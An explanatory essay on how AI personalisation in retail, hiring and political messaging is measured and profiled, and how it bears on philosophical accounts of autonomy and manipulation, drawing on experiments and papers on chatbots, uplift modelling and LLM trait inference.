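# How AI personalisation influences buying, hiring and voting, and what it does to individual autonomy

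## What personalised influence is and how its effects are measured

Personalised influence is the attempt to change what people choose by tailoring what they see or hear to data about them. Shops, employers, political campaigns and online platforms now do much of this with artificial intelligence (AI). Critics see it as a threat to autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons, values and motives. How serious the threat is depends partly on how strong the influence is and how much of that strength comes from personal data.

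If a shopper who has ordered dog food for years asks a retailer's chatbot about robot vacuum cleaners, the chatbot may begin its answer with pet hair. Amazon says its shopping assistant works in much this way and can also reorder things a customer bought or browsed before. Bennett (2026) reported in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* that 49% of consumers surveyed by the National Retail Federation, the American trade body, planned to use AI for holiday purchases.

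Hiring software can influence both the recruiter and the applicant. Suppose a man applies for a job as a warehouse manager, the software ranks his application fortieth out of three hundred by score, and the recruiter reads only the first twenty. The recruiter reads the applications in an order she did not choose, and may think better of a candidate because of a high score. The applicant loses his chance without learning why, and if he suspects that software screens applications first, he may rewrite his next one to suit it.

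In the third case, a campaign sends a voter an advert about hospital waiting times because of her age and district, while her neighbour gets one about taxes. Later she asks a chatbot how the parties differ, and its reply draws on what she has already told it about herself.

Together, the systems in these cases do five things. They profile people, inferring traits or likely behaviour from records such as purchases and clicks. They rank products, posts or candidates, which affects which ones a person notices; software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger set is called a recommender system. They target messages, choosing who receives which one. They converse with people, usually through a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and can answer a person's objections as they come up. And they score people, turning what is known about them into a number, such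 as a predicted fit for a job, that somebody else acts on.

Some personalised influence is persuasion, meaning any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. A campaign advert, for example, leaves the voter with the same candidates but is meant to change which one she chooses. Ranking and scoring can also influence people by narrowing their options. A job-seeker who never sees a vacancy will not apply for it, even though nobody has changed his mind, so an experiment that measures only changes of opinion will miss this effect. Persuasion and narrowing can occur together, as when a shopping assistant names three vacuum cleaners out of two hundred and then argues for one of them.

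### Measuring an effect

A message has an effect if people act differently from how they would have acted without it. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so researchers compare people exposed to an influence with a comparable group who were not, called the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference in outcome between the two groups. Assigning people at random is the most reliable way to make the groups comparable, because it spreads keen buyers, sceptics and everyone else roughly evenly across them, including people who differ in ways that no one thought to record.

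A large cross-border online retailer ran such an experiment in September and October 2023 on 44,614 customers who had sent in a question before buying. About two-thirds of them got a chatbot, while the rest, the control group, got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, after first checking that the groups had been alike beforehand in traits such as age, past orders and past spending. The chatbot raised the share of customers who went on to buy something by 1.31 percentage points, from about 6.0% in the control group to about 7.3%.

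A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. The same change is also a 22% increase relative to the control group, which sounds much larger. A given relative increase amounts to fewer percentage points when few people act at all. In another of the retailer's experiments, on push notifications to 13.7 million customers, assignment to a group that received some AI-written messages raised the share who bought by 3.0% in relative terms. The starting share was only 0.16%, so the gain was about five extra buyers per 100,000 people.

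Chance also leaves some differences between groups, and a confidence interval shows how much these could affect the estimate. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The standard errors that Fang and colleagues report imply an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points for the chatbot's effect on the share who bought. For the estimated 16.3% increase in sales, the interval is about 5% to 28%. The chatbot almost certainly raised sales, but the size of the increase is far less certain than the 16.3% figure suggests.

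The size of an effect also depends on what the control group gets. A notice that nobody is available may put customers off, which would make the chatbot seem more effective than it is, so the retailer ran further comparisons. Customers who had the chatbot with human staff as backup spent 11.5% more than customers who had human staff alone, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

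Researchers must also decide what to count. Attitude outcomes record what people say they think: a rating of a message, or a stated view before and after reading it. Behavioural outcomes record what they do, such as buying, applying or voting. Attitudes are cheaper to measure, and they are an unsafe guide to conduct. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments with chatbots that asked for charitable donations, in which changes to the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently alter what they gave. Even within attitudes there is a distinction to keep, since a reader may call a message persuasive and hold the same opinion afterwards. (In political experiments, too, effects on attitudes have proved a poor predictor of effects on behaviour.)

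In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured both kinds of outcome in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants. Each person read six charity appeals, rated how persuasive they were, and divided a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers passed on the donations. Ten cents is a very small sacrifice, so the results may not carry over to larger decisions, such as buying a sofa or pledging a monthly donation.

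Finally, a shift in opinion measured just after a conversation may fade within days, so stronger studies test the same people again later. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most research on persuasion by LLMs uses one-off tests, which often involve only rating a single fixed message.

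### Separating personalisation from persuasion

A tailored message can work well even if the tailoring adds little. Suppose a charity randomly divides people into three groups. In the group that receives no message, 20% donate. In the group that receives a generic message, 28% donate. In the group that receives messages tailored to each person's age, interests and past giving, 29% donate.

The tailored message has a persuasive effect of 9 percentage points, from 20% to 29%. The generic message, which uses no personal data, has an effect of 8 points. The personalisation effect is the extra persuasive effect of a tailored message over the same kind of message untailored, so here it is 1 point. A firm that sells tailored messaging could truthfully advertise the 9 points, and a critic alarmed by data-driven persuasion could quote the same number, but neither would have shown that the personal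 data mattered much.

Small differences of this kind take large samples to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 8-point effect of the generic message would run from about 4 to 12 points, enough to show that the message worked. The interval around the 1-point personalisation effect would run from about −3 to +5, so it would be unclear whether tailoring helped, harmed or did nothing. The charity would need nearly 16,000 people in each group for that interval to exclude zero, given the same percentages. A small study that finds no personalisation effect has therefore often shown only that the effect is not large.

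The measured effect of personalisation also depends on what the personalised message is compared with. Caffier and colleagues tested generic appeals, appeals tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and falsely personalised appeals tailored to somebody quite different. An LLM and human writers each produced all three kinds; the human writers were students trained in behavioural science in the first experiment and lay people with a financial incentive in the second. They found a gain from personalisation in one experiment and a penalty for false personalisation in the other. A study that compares well-matched messages only with mismatched ones combines the two effects. If mismatched messages in the invented example brought in 25%, tailoring would seem to add 4 percentage points, when it adds only 1 to a decent generic appeal. Every participant in the actual experiments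 read appeals, so the results can show how one kind of appeal compares with another but not how much giving the appeals produced in total.

In the push notification experiment mentioned earlier, the control group saw about 2,000 distinct messages, all written by people, while the AI system produced nearly 2.7 million variants for the other group. The messages differed in both author and degree of tailoring, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused any extra sales.

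Experiments that isolate the effect of personalisation have had mixed results. Some found that messages fitted to a reader's personality or values were more effective than generic ones, as *Sensed but Not Told* notes, while other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises similar findings by Argyle and colleagues, whose AI-written messages clearly changed attitudes but benefited only modestly from personalisation.

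### Why retailers' figures mislead

Retailers' own figures are far larger than any from these experiments. The American department store Macy's launched a chatbot called Ask Macy's in March 2026. A company spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that, during testing, revenue per visit was 4.75 times higher among customers who used it than among those who did not. *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (Axios, 2026) reported that orders from users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, were on average about 35% larger than those from non-users. Amazon said in 2025 that customers who used its assistant, then called Rufus, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive forecast more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not otherwise have happened. Comparing users with non-users cannot establish that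 any sales were incremental.

Customers chose whether to use the assistant, so the comparison is open to self-selection, since those who used it may have been about to spend more anyway. To see how large the resulting bias can be, suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, of whom 200 are heavy buyers who spend $100 a month and 800 are light buyers who spend $20. The shop adds an assistant that doesn't change anyone's spending. Heavy buyers visit more often and are more curious about the assistant, so 120 of them try it, compared with 80 of the light buyers.

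| Group | Heavy buyers | Light buyers | Average monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the assistant | 120 | 80 | $68 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 720 | $28 |
| Offered it at random | 100 | 400 | $36 |
| Not offered it | 100 | 400 | $36 |

The shop can truthfully announce that users of its assistant spend more than twice as much as other customers, even though the assistant had no effect on spending. If the shop had offered the assistant to a random half of its customers and compared the two halves, as in the last two rows, it would have found no difference.

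A similar effect probably explains a good part of the real figures, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. Macy's chief customer and digital officer acknowledged that users may be primed to spend because they are looking for a specific item, such as an outfit for an event (Munis, 2026, *Macy's just launched an AI-powered shopping assistant*). The analyst Andrew Lipsman attributes the larger orders at Walmart and Amazon to shoppers who already bought heavily online (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Walmart, Amazon, and Kroger now sell ads inside their AI shopping assistants*). The shopping task can matter as much as the shopper. The grocer Albertsons reports orders about 26% larger when customers use its fuller assistant to find recipes and ingredients, but Okoone, a technology vendor, points out that someone planning several meals has reason both to use such an assistant and to buy more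 food.

People who use an AI assistant can be very different from those who don't. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 million customers of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, 6% of whom had tried its chatbot. Over about two months in 2025, customers who had tried it spent an average of 797 minutes logged in, against 355 for the rest, and placed 4.0 orders against 2.5. Many had first used the chatbot before the two months began, so these gaps could in principle include some effect of the chatbot. Use also varied with loyalty status, with 12.8% of customers in a top tier having tried the chatbot, against 4.7% in a lower one. That difference is harder to explain as an effect of the chatbot. The researchers note that heavy users of the platform also come across the chatbot's icon more often, and they present their findings as a description,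 not as an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

Comparing users only with non-users who resemble them may not fix the problem, even with detailed data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this approach on 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. It tried to recover their results without the control groups, by matching people who saw an advert with similar people who did not. Facebook's delivery system did most of the selecting, favouring people it predicted would respond. The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, and few retailers or outside analysts could hope for better data. In the experiments, the median advertising campaign raised purchases by 5%, but the two statistical methods put the median at 24% and 64%.

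A retailer cannot force customers to talk to a chatbot, but it can randomise who is offered one or who is invited to try it. *From Prompt to Purchase*, a 2026 observational study of brand recommendations by AI assistants, says such designs would be needed to rule out the remaining explanations for its results. Macy's came close to this design when it tested its chatbot on about half of the visitors to its website. If it chose that half at random, it could measure the effect of offering the chatbot by comparing the average spending of everyone in that half, including the many who ignored the chatbot, with the average for the other half. The 4.75 figure instead compares users with non-users.

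## What autonomy means and when influence becomes manipulation

An experiment can show that a sales pitch raised sales, but the increase may be the same whether the seller informed, flattered or tricked customers. To tell these apart, we need some idea of what makes a choice a person's own and how influence can undermine that. Philosophers explain both in several ways and disagree even about ordinary cases.

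A widow goes into a furniture shop to buy a lamp. The shop assistant has served her before and knows that she lives alone and rarely has visitors. He chats to her for half an hour, asks about her husband, and turns the conversation to family dinners and how people always gather at a big table. He earns commission and suspects that she has nobody to invite, but he says nothing false. She orders a dining table for eight and goes home pleased.

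### What makes a choice a person's own

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. In Frankfurt's terms, as Sider explains in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that leads to action. On this view, people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on. Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt give the example of an unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

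Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy has a similar structure to Frankfurt's account of free will. He describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of deeper values. By this test, a purchase is autonomous if the buyer, on reflection, endorses the desire that led to it. The widow's choice was her own, whatever the assistant did to influence it, if she thinks it over that evening and is glad that she acted on the hope of company, but not if she thinks it was foolish to buy furniture because she was lonely.

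But someone may have manipulated the person's reflection too. De Marco and Cyr discuss two cases from the philosopher Alfred Mele in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Chuck, who enjoys killing people, was uneasy as a boy about his pleasure in torturing animals, and he deliberately hardened himself until the unease went away. Sally was gentle until brainwashers gave her Chuck's values overnight. Both now fully endorse their wish to kill, so both pass Frankfurt's test, yet Sally's wish hardly seems her own. Dworkin dealt with such cases by also requiring that the person's reflection be free of manipulation and deception. That is sensible, but it makes the theory of autonomy depend on a theory of manipulation.

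John Christman holds that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it after learning how she came to have it. If they learned that the assistant brought up family dinners because he knew they were lonely, many people in the widow's place would disown the wish for the table, even if they had been happy with it until then. A common counterexample is a woman whose parents raised her to be servile and to think such an upbringing right. She would approve of her own history if she learned it. Christman therefore adds that the history must not have distorted her ability to judge it. But upbringing shapes everyone's judgement to some extent, and it is hard to say where distortion begins.

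In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that autonomous people must be able to reflect on their motives and endorse them, but need not do so every time. This addresses the worry that these theories can seem to demand too much reflection for everyday choices, such as buying a lamp. They also distinguish two requirements for autonomy: competence, the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, accepting the values behind the choice as one's own. The widow is a competent shopper on most days, but half an hour of talk that keeps her away from practical questions may make her less competent that afternoon.

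In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz wrote that the ideal of autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". To do so, they need the mental abilities to choose, adequate options and independence from the will of others. The widow has plenty of options, since she can buy the lamp or leave, but her independence is the problem. Raz wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The sale can therefore fail Raz's test even if the widow would happily endorse it. A counterexample to Raz is the political prisoner who refuses to recant. He has almost no options and lives under other people's control, yet he seems to govern himself better than most shoppers do. Raz's defenders can answer that the prisoner has a strong will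 but not an autonomous life.

Relational theorists, among them Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, object to the idea that an autonomous person decides alone. People learn from others how to make up their own minds, and they need others to take their decisions seriously. Some relational theorists treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, while others make social standing part of what autonomy is, so that a person dominated by another lacks it whatever she thinks of her situation. Their test is whether her relationships give her the confidence and standing to decide for herself. By that test, the widow lacked support even before she entered the shop, because she had nobody to talk the purchase over with, and the assistant may have been the friendliest person she had met all week. The usual counterexample is a woman who, after years of thought, joins a strict religious order and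 vows obedience. A theory that denies her autonomy because she is subordinate seems to replace her values with the theorist's.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

The assistant could instead have told her that the table was solid oak, that it folded down to seat two and that the price would go up on Friday. That would have been rational persuasion, because she could have checked and weighed each claim. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

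The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), defines coercion as the threatened or actual use of force, and allows a looser sense that includes an employer's threat to sack someone who will not work on Saturdays. For Susser and colleagues, coercion constrains people's options until only one is rational. The assistant would come close to coercion if he refused to hand over a lamp she had already paid for until she ordered the table. Coercion is morally very different from rational persuasion, but both are normally done openly.

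Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which a seller can do without lying. Sunstein's example is an airline ticket that costs "just $199" until extra fees bring the total to $299. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way of influencing somebody covertly. The assistant's talk about dinners may be another.

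Persuasion in the broad sense includes manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues classify it that way. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is a resulting belief or action that is bad for them. If the widow had resisted and left with only the lamp, the assistant would still have done her process harm, which sales figures cannot measure, but no outcome harm.

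A nudge changes the setting in which people make a choice. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea, define it as altering behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in Yeung, 2016, *'Hypernudge'*). Their best-known example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food where customers will see it first. Susser and colleagues find this layout plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice, though they add that it may still be justified. They regard nutrition labels as innocent because labels help people to think.

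Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is unavoidable, because something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. He cannot help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The reply therefore fails as a general defence, though it does show that there is no neutral layout to use as a standard. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, relies more on openness, and thinks a convincing ethical objection is less likely when a nudge has a legitimate aim and is fully transparent.

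### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The assistant fits this definition fairly well. The widow knows that shops want to sell furniture, but she takes the talk about dinners for friendliness. In a similar example of theirs, a psychiatrist's adverts reach people suspected of having depression at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would not object to the same psychiatrist's contact details on a health website.

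However, much of what people ordinarily call manipulation is not hidden. Anyone can recognise a guilt trip or a teenager's nagging. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), imagines a marketing expert called Zaire who starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt at manipulation, because people can take an influence into account once they know about it. Klenk objects that whether a seller manipulated a customer would then depend on whether she noticed, and that she would seem partly to blame if she did not. Klenk is surely right about the seller's conduct, since the assistant does the same thing whether or not the widow notices. But concealment still matters to her, because she cannot guard against an influence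 she has not noticed.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation by its aim, which is to produce beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief can be false, an emotion can be out of proportion, and attention can settle on something that matters little to the decision. The assistant makes no false statement, but he keeps the widow's mind on imaginary dinners when the size of her flat and the number of her friends matter more.

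The 1996 account does not easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which work by pressure and may leave the target seeing the situation clearly. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) includes them by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. On this view, manipulative pressure works because the target gives in when she thinks she should not. The definition neatly unites trickery and pressure, but it may not cover every case. For example, a parent who buys a phone to end the nagging may reasonably decide that the peace is worth the money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Noggle concedes that the claim about akrasia may not convince everyone.

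According to Klenk, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show her any reasons she has for doing so. He need not care whether such reasons exist. Even if the widow would enjoy a big table, the assistant is manipulative because he would have talked about family dinners anyway, since that sort of talk sells tables. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators can be painstaking. The definition is very broad. It includes parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat, and Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition.

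Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his later book, he describes it as influence that fails to respect that capacity. Both versions allow for degrees. In the 2015 paper, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a road sign about deer is clearly not, and redesigning a website to draw customers to its most expensive products is borderline. How much deliberation is sufficient depends on the decision. Buying a table for eight deserves a good deal of deliberation, so the assistant's conduct is well inside the definition, but the same chat before the sale of a box of chocolates might not be. Klenk objects that many influences are innocent even though they do not aim at deliberation. Sunstein partly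 agrees, and admits that his definition does not settle how to treat immediate attractions, such as a liking for a food, that nobody needs to deliberate about.

All four accounts make the assistant a manipulator in the story as first told. Changing one detail at a time separates them.

| Change to the story | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The widow sees what he is doing and buys the table anyway | An attempt only | Manipulation, if she buys against her own better judgement | Manipulation | Less manipulative, if she had a fair chance to weigh the purchase |
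| He sincerely believes the table will bring her company, but hides why he raised the subject | Manipulation, though kindly meant | Not manipulation on the 1996 account, because he thinks her hope well founded | Depends on whether he meant to show her a reason | Manipulative, if the talk still crowds out deliberation |

Part of the disagreement is whether to judge influence by the seller's attitude to his method, as Klenk does, or by what the customer noticed, as Susser and colleagues do. It is also unsettled whether successful manipulation always reduces the target's autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that victims of manipulation can remain fully autonomous.

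### From nudge to hypernudge

Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the individual. She compares a speed hump with navigation in Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. If a driver ignores a suggested turning, Google Maps suggests a new route based on the car's position and the current traffic.

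Yeung describes three kinds of continual adjustment. The software changes what a person sees in response to her own behaviour and surroundings. It sends data about her back to the designer, who can store it and reuse it for other purposes. It also changes what she sees in response to trends in the whole population. Suppose the widow shops online instead. The site records that she browses late in the evening and lingers over pictures of families, so it shows her more of them. The company uses data about her purchase for other products. If people who have recently stopped buying for two tend to respond to the same pictures, the site can show them to the next such customer before she has shown any interest in them. The result is a changing set of nudges that one company can apply to millions of people at once.

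Yeung calls these techniques extremely powerful. Constant adjustment gives a company a way to learn what works on a particular person, but only experiments can show how much it changes people's choices.

The online version also raises a difficulty about intention. Software that tests thousands of layouts may end up using family pictures because they sell more tables. If nobody at the company thought about loneliness, then on a strict reading of Susser and colleagues, who require the influence to be intentional, nobody has manipulated the widow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses, including dropping the requirement of intention and saying that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Another is to ask whether the designers took enough care to keep their system from influencing people in manipulative ways. This last response seems the most useful for judging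 a company, because a company can be at fault for a method it never chose but could have checked for.

### Five questions to ask about an influence

Philosophers may never agree on a definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen thinks none is possible, because cases of manipulation resemble one another without sharing any essential feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill has argued that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify which feature of an influence prompts the complaint, and then to ask whether that feature is a problem. Together, the accounts of autonomy and manipulation provide five questions for doing this.

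- Is the influence hidden? This depends on what the person notices and also on what she could easily find out, such as why a particular advert reached her.
- Does it bypass or distort her reasoning? An influence can be quite open and still work by keeping her mind off what matters to the decision.
- Would she endorse it? She may be happy with what she ended up wanting and object to how she came to want it.
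- Does it shrink her options? The shop assistant left the widow's options as they were, but a ranking or a hiring score can remove some before the person ever sees them.
- Who controls it? Someone who can see the settings and switch them off is in a different position from someone whose choices a company arranges for its own ends.

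## How systems profile people and predict their responses

A furniture site has to use a lonely customer's visits to predict what she will do next before it can adapt to her. Most systems start by collecting records about her and summarising them as features. They then compress the features into a list of numbers that represents her, and compare that list with an advert or product to estimate the probability that she will click or buy.

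### From records to a probability

The site logs her clicks, searches and purchases, and her phone may supply her location. Data brokers sell records that other firms collected. If the site has a chatbot, the site can also keep whatever she types into it. A feature is a measurable fact drawn from these records, such as eleven visits in a month, eight of them after ten at night.

In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues at Yandex, the Russian search company, give an unusually full account of the later steps. They describe a system that merges a person's searches, clicks and encounters with adverts into one timeline of up to 8,192 events. An AI model then converts the timeline into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model learned to do this from a year of people's histories, by predicting which adverts they clicked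 and what they would click or search for next. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, and no single number need represent age or loneliness, but the vector may carry information about both. A company can therefore exploit a customer's loneliness without recording that she is lonely.

Each advert has a vector too. The system multiplies the customer's numbers by the advert's, pair by pair, and adds the results to get a score. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The customer's is (1, −2), a dining table advert's is (−1, 1) and a lamp advert's is (2, 3). The table scores −1 − 2 = −3 and the lamp 2 − 6 = −4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), turns these scores into click probabilities of about 4.7% and 1.8%, so the system favours the table.

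All this has to happen within a few hundred milliseconds, while the page loads. Yandex therefore computes the long-history vector in advance, then combines it with a second vector based on the person's latest actions and the current page. In live tests, the new system raised revenue from search adverts by 2.26% and from adverts on partner sites and apps by 0.43%.

Few companies have extensive data on the people they profile. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026), which describes a system at the advertising firm Teads, reports that many advert requests from ordinary websites include no user history. Browsing records exist only for people who opted in, and they tend to be short.

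### Who will act and who will change

A click probability, or propensity, is a forecast of who will act. An advertiser who wants extra sales needs a different number, the uplift, which is the change in a person's probability of acting that is caused by showing them a message:

uplift = P(act if shown) − P(act if not shown)

Suppose that person A has a 60% chance of buying a tent without seeing an advert and a 62% chance after seeing it. For person B the chances are 10% and 18%. A system that targets likely buyers picks A, while one that targets uplift, the increase caused by the advert, picks B. If the seller advertises to 100 people like A, 62 of them buy and the campaign looks very successful, but the advert caused only two of those sales. If the seller advertises to 100 people like B, only 18 buy, but the advert caused eight of those sales.

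*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) sets out four groups into which marketers divide people. Sure things buy with or without the message, lost causes never buy, persuadables buy only if they get it, and do-not-disturbs buy only if they don't. A trial can show only the net effect of the message, not which group a given person belongs to. An uplift of two percentage points in purchases could mean that every hundred people include two persuadables and no do-not-disturbs, or ten persuadables and eight do-not-disturbs.

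People who are already likely to act can still be good targets. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials with over 53,000 college students in New York, some of whom got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. The best targets were students with middling chances of applying, but even those most likely to apply were a good choice, since many needed only a reminder. The obvious plan of concentrating on the students least likely to apply would have done very badly. Reminding a well-chosen half of the students could have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. However, Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study of customer retention by Ascarza, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting by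 estimated uplift. Only an experiment can settle which pattern holds in a given case.

Spotify uses randomised experiments to decide when a recommendation is worth making. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary recommender system favours an artist's devoted fans, who are easy to predict but would have found a new album anyway. Spotify already withheld some recommendations at random, and its engineers used the results to train a model that estimates the probability that a user will stream an item soon after seeing it recommended, and the probability that she will stream it within two days if she doesn't see the recommendation. Because the time limits differ, subtracting the second probability from the first would not accurately measure how much the recommendation increases the chance of streaming. The system instead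 recommends an item only if the first probability is high enough and the second low enough.

In a two-week test on millions of users, this rule cut recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% interval −0.86% to +0.21%), so any loss was small. This result doesn't support the engineers' inference that the remaining 93% of recommendations caused extra listening, because the size of the cut depends on where they set the two thresholds, and many recommendations lead to no listening at all.

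Snap, the company behind Snapchat, scores people by how much adverts change their behaviour. Shi, Grotts and colleagues (2025) call this score "user influenceability" in *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework*. They train one model on people in past trials who could see the adverts and another on people from whom Snap withheld them. The score is the difference between the two models' predictions. Snap computes these scores for hundreds of millions of users every week, using around 1,000 features. It also estimates how much seeing more adverts reduces each user's activity on the app.

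### How well systems infer traits

Vectors and uplift scores can be used without identifying any trait, but a campaign that wants to reach older voters needs to know or guess people's ages. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted personal characteristics from Facebook likes in 2013. They condensed a table of which users had liked which of 55,000 items into 100 numbers per user, then based their predictions on those numbers. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

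A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the "Big Five" personality traits, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 lets a program correctly place only about 63% of people in the upper or lower half for a trait, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

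LLMs made it possible to infer personal attributes from ordinary text without a purpose-built model. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes. In one example, a writer complains of waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. GPT-4's first answer matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The researchers had assigned the labels by reading the profiles and kept only those they were fairly sure of, so the test measured agreement with careful human readers on traits those readers could work out.

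Later tests mostly confirm that the method works. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the real Reddit histories of 208 people who had stated their age or sex on the site, after removing comments that revealed the answer. The method was right 92% of the time, though an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. Most of the information was in very few posts. The paper's own system cited about 3% of a typical user's posts as evidence. An LLM given only those posts got 52% of answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of posts picked at random. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used made-up profiles combining text and images, the best model averaged 54% across twelve attributes, while human participants averaged 36%.

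These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would be right. If two-thirds of users are men, labelling everyone male is right two-thirds of the time. Zaman and Garimella (2026) make this comparison possible in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and had an LLM infer each person's traits from the rest. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used even less direct evidence, the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers.

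| Trait | Evidence | Correct | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | ChatGPT history | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | ChatGPT history | 76% | 66% |
| Age, four brackets | ChatGPT history | 52% | 40% |
| Gender | Facebook adverts | 75% | 64% |
| Age, seven brackets | Facebook adverts | 41% | 21% |
| Party preference | Facebook adverts | 40% | 20% |
| Income, twelve brackets | Facebook adverts | 9% | 9% |

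For the ChatGPT rows, and for gender in the advert study, the simple guess is the most common answer among the participants, calculated from the published results. For the other advert rows, it is the better of two guesses based on Australian population figures. Those guesses may be too easy to beat, especially for politics, because only 3% of the volunteers shared the country's most common party preference. Even so, the adverts people see reveal something about them, though not their exact income.

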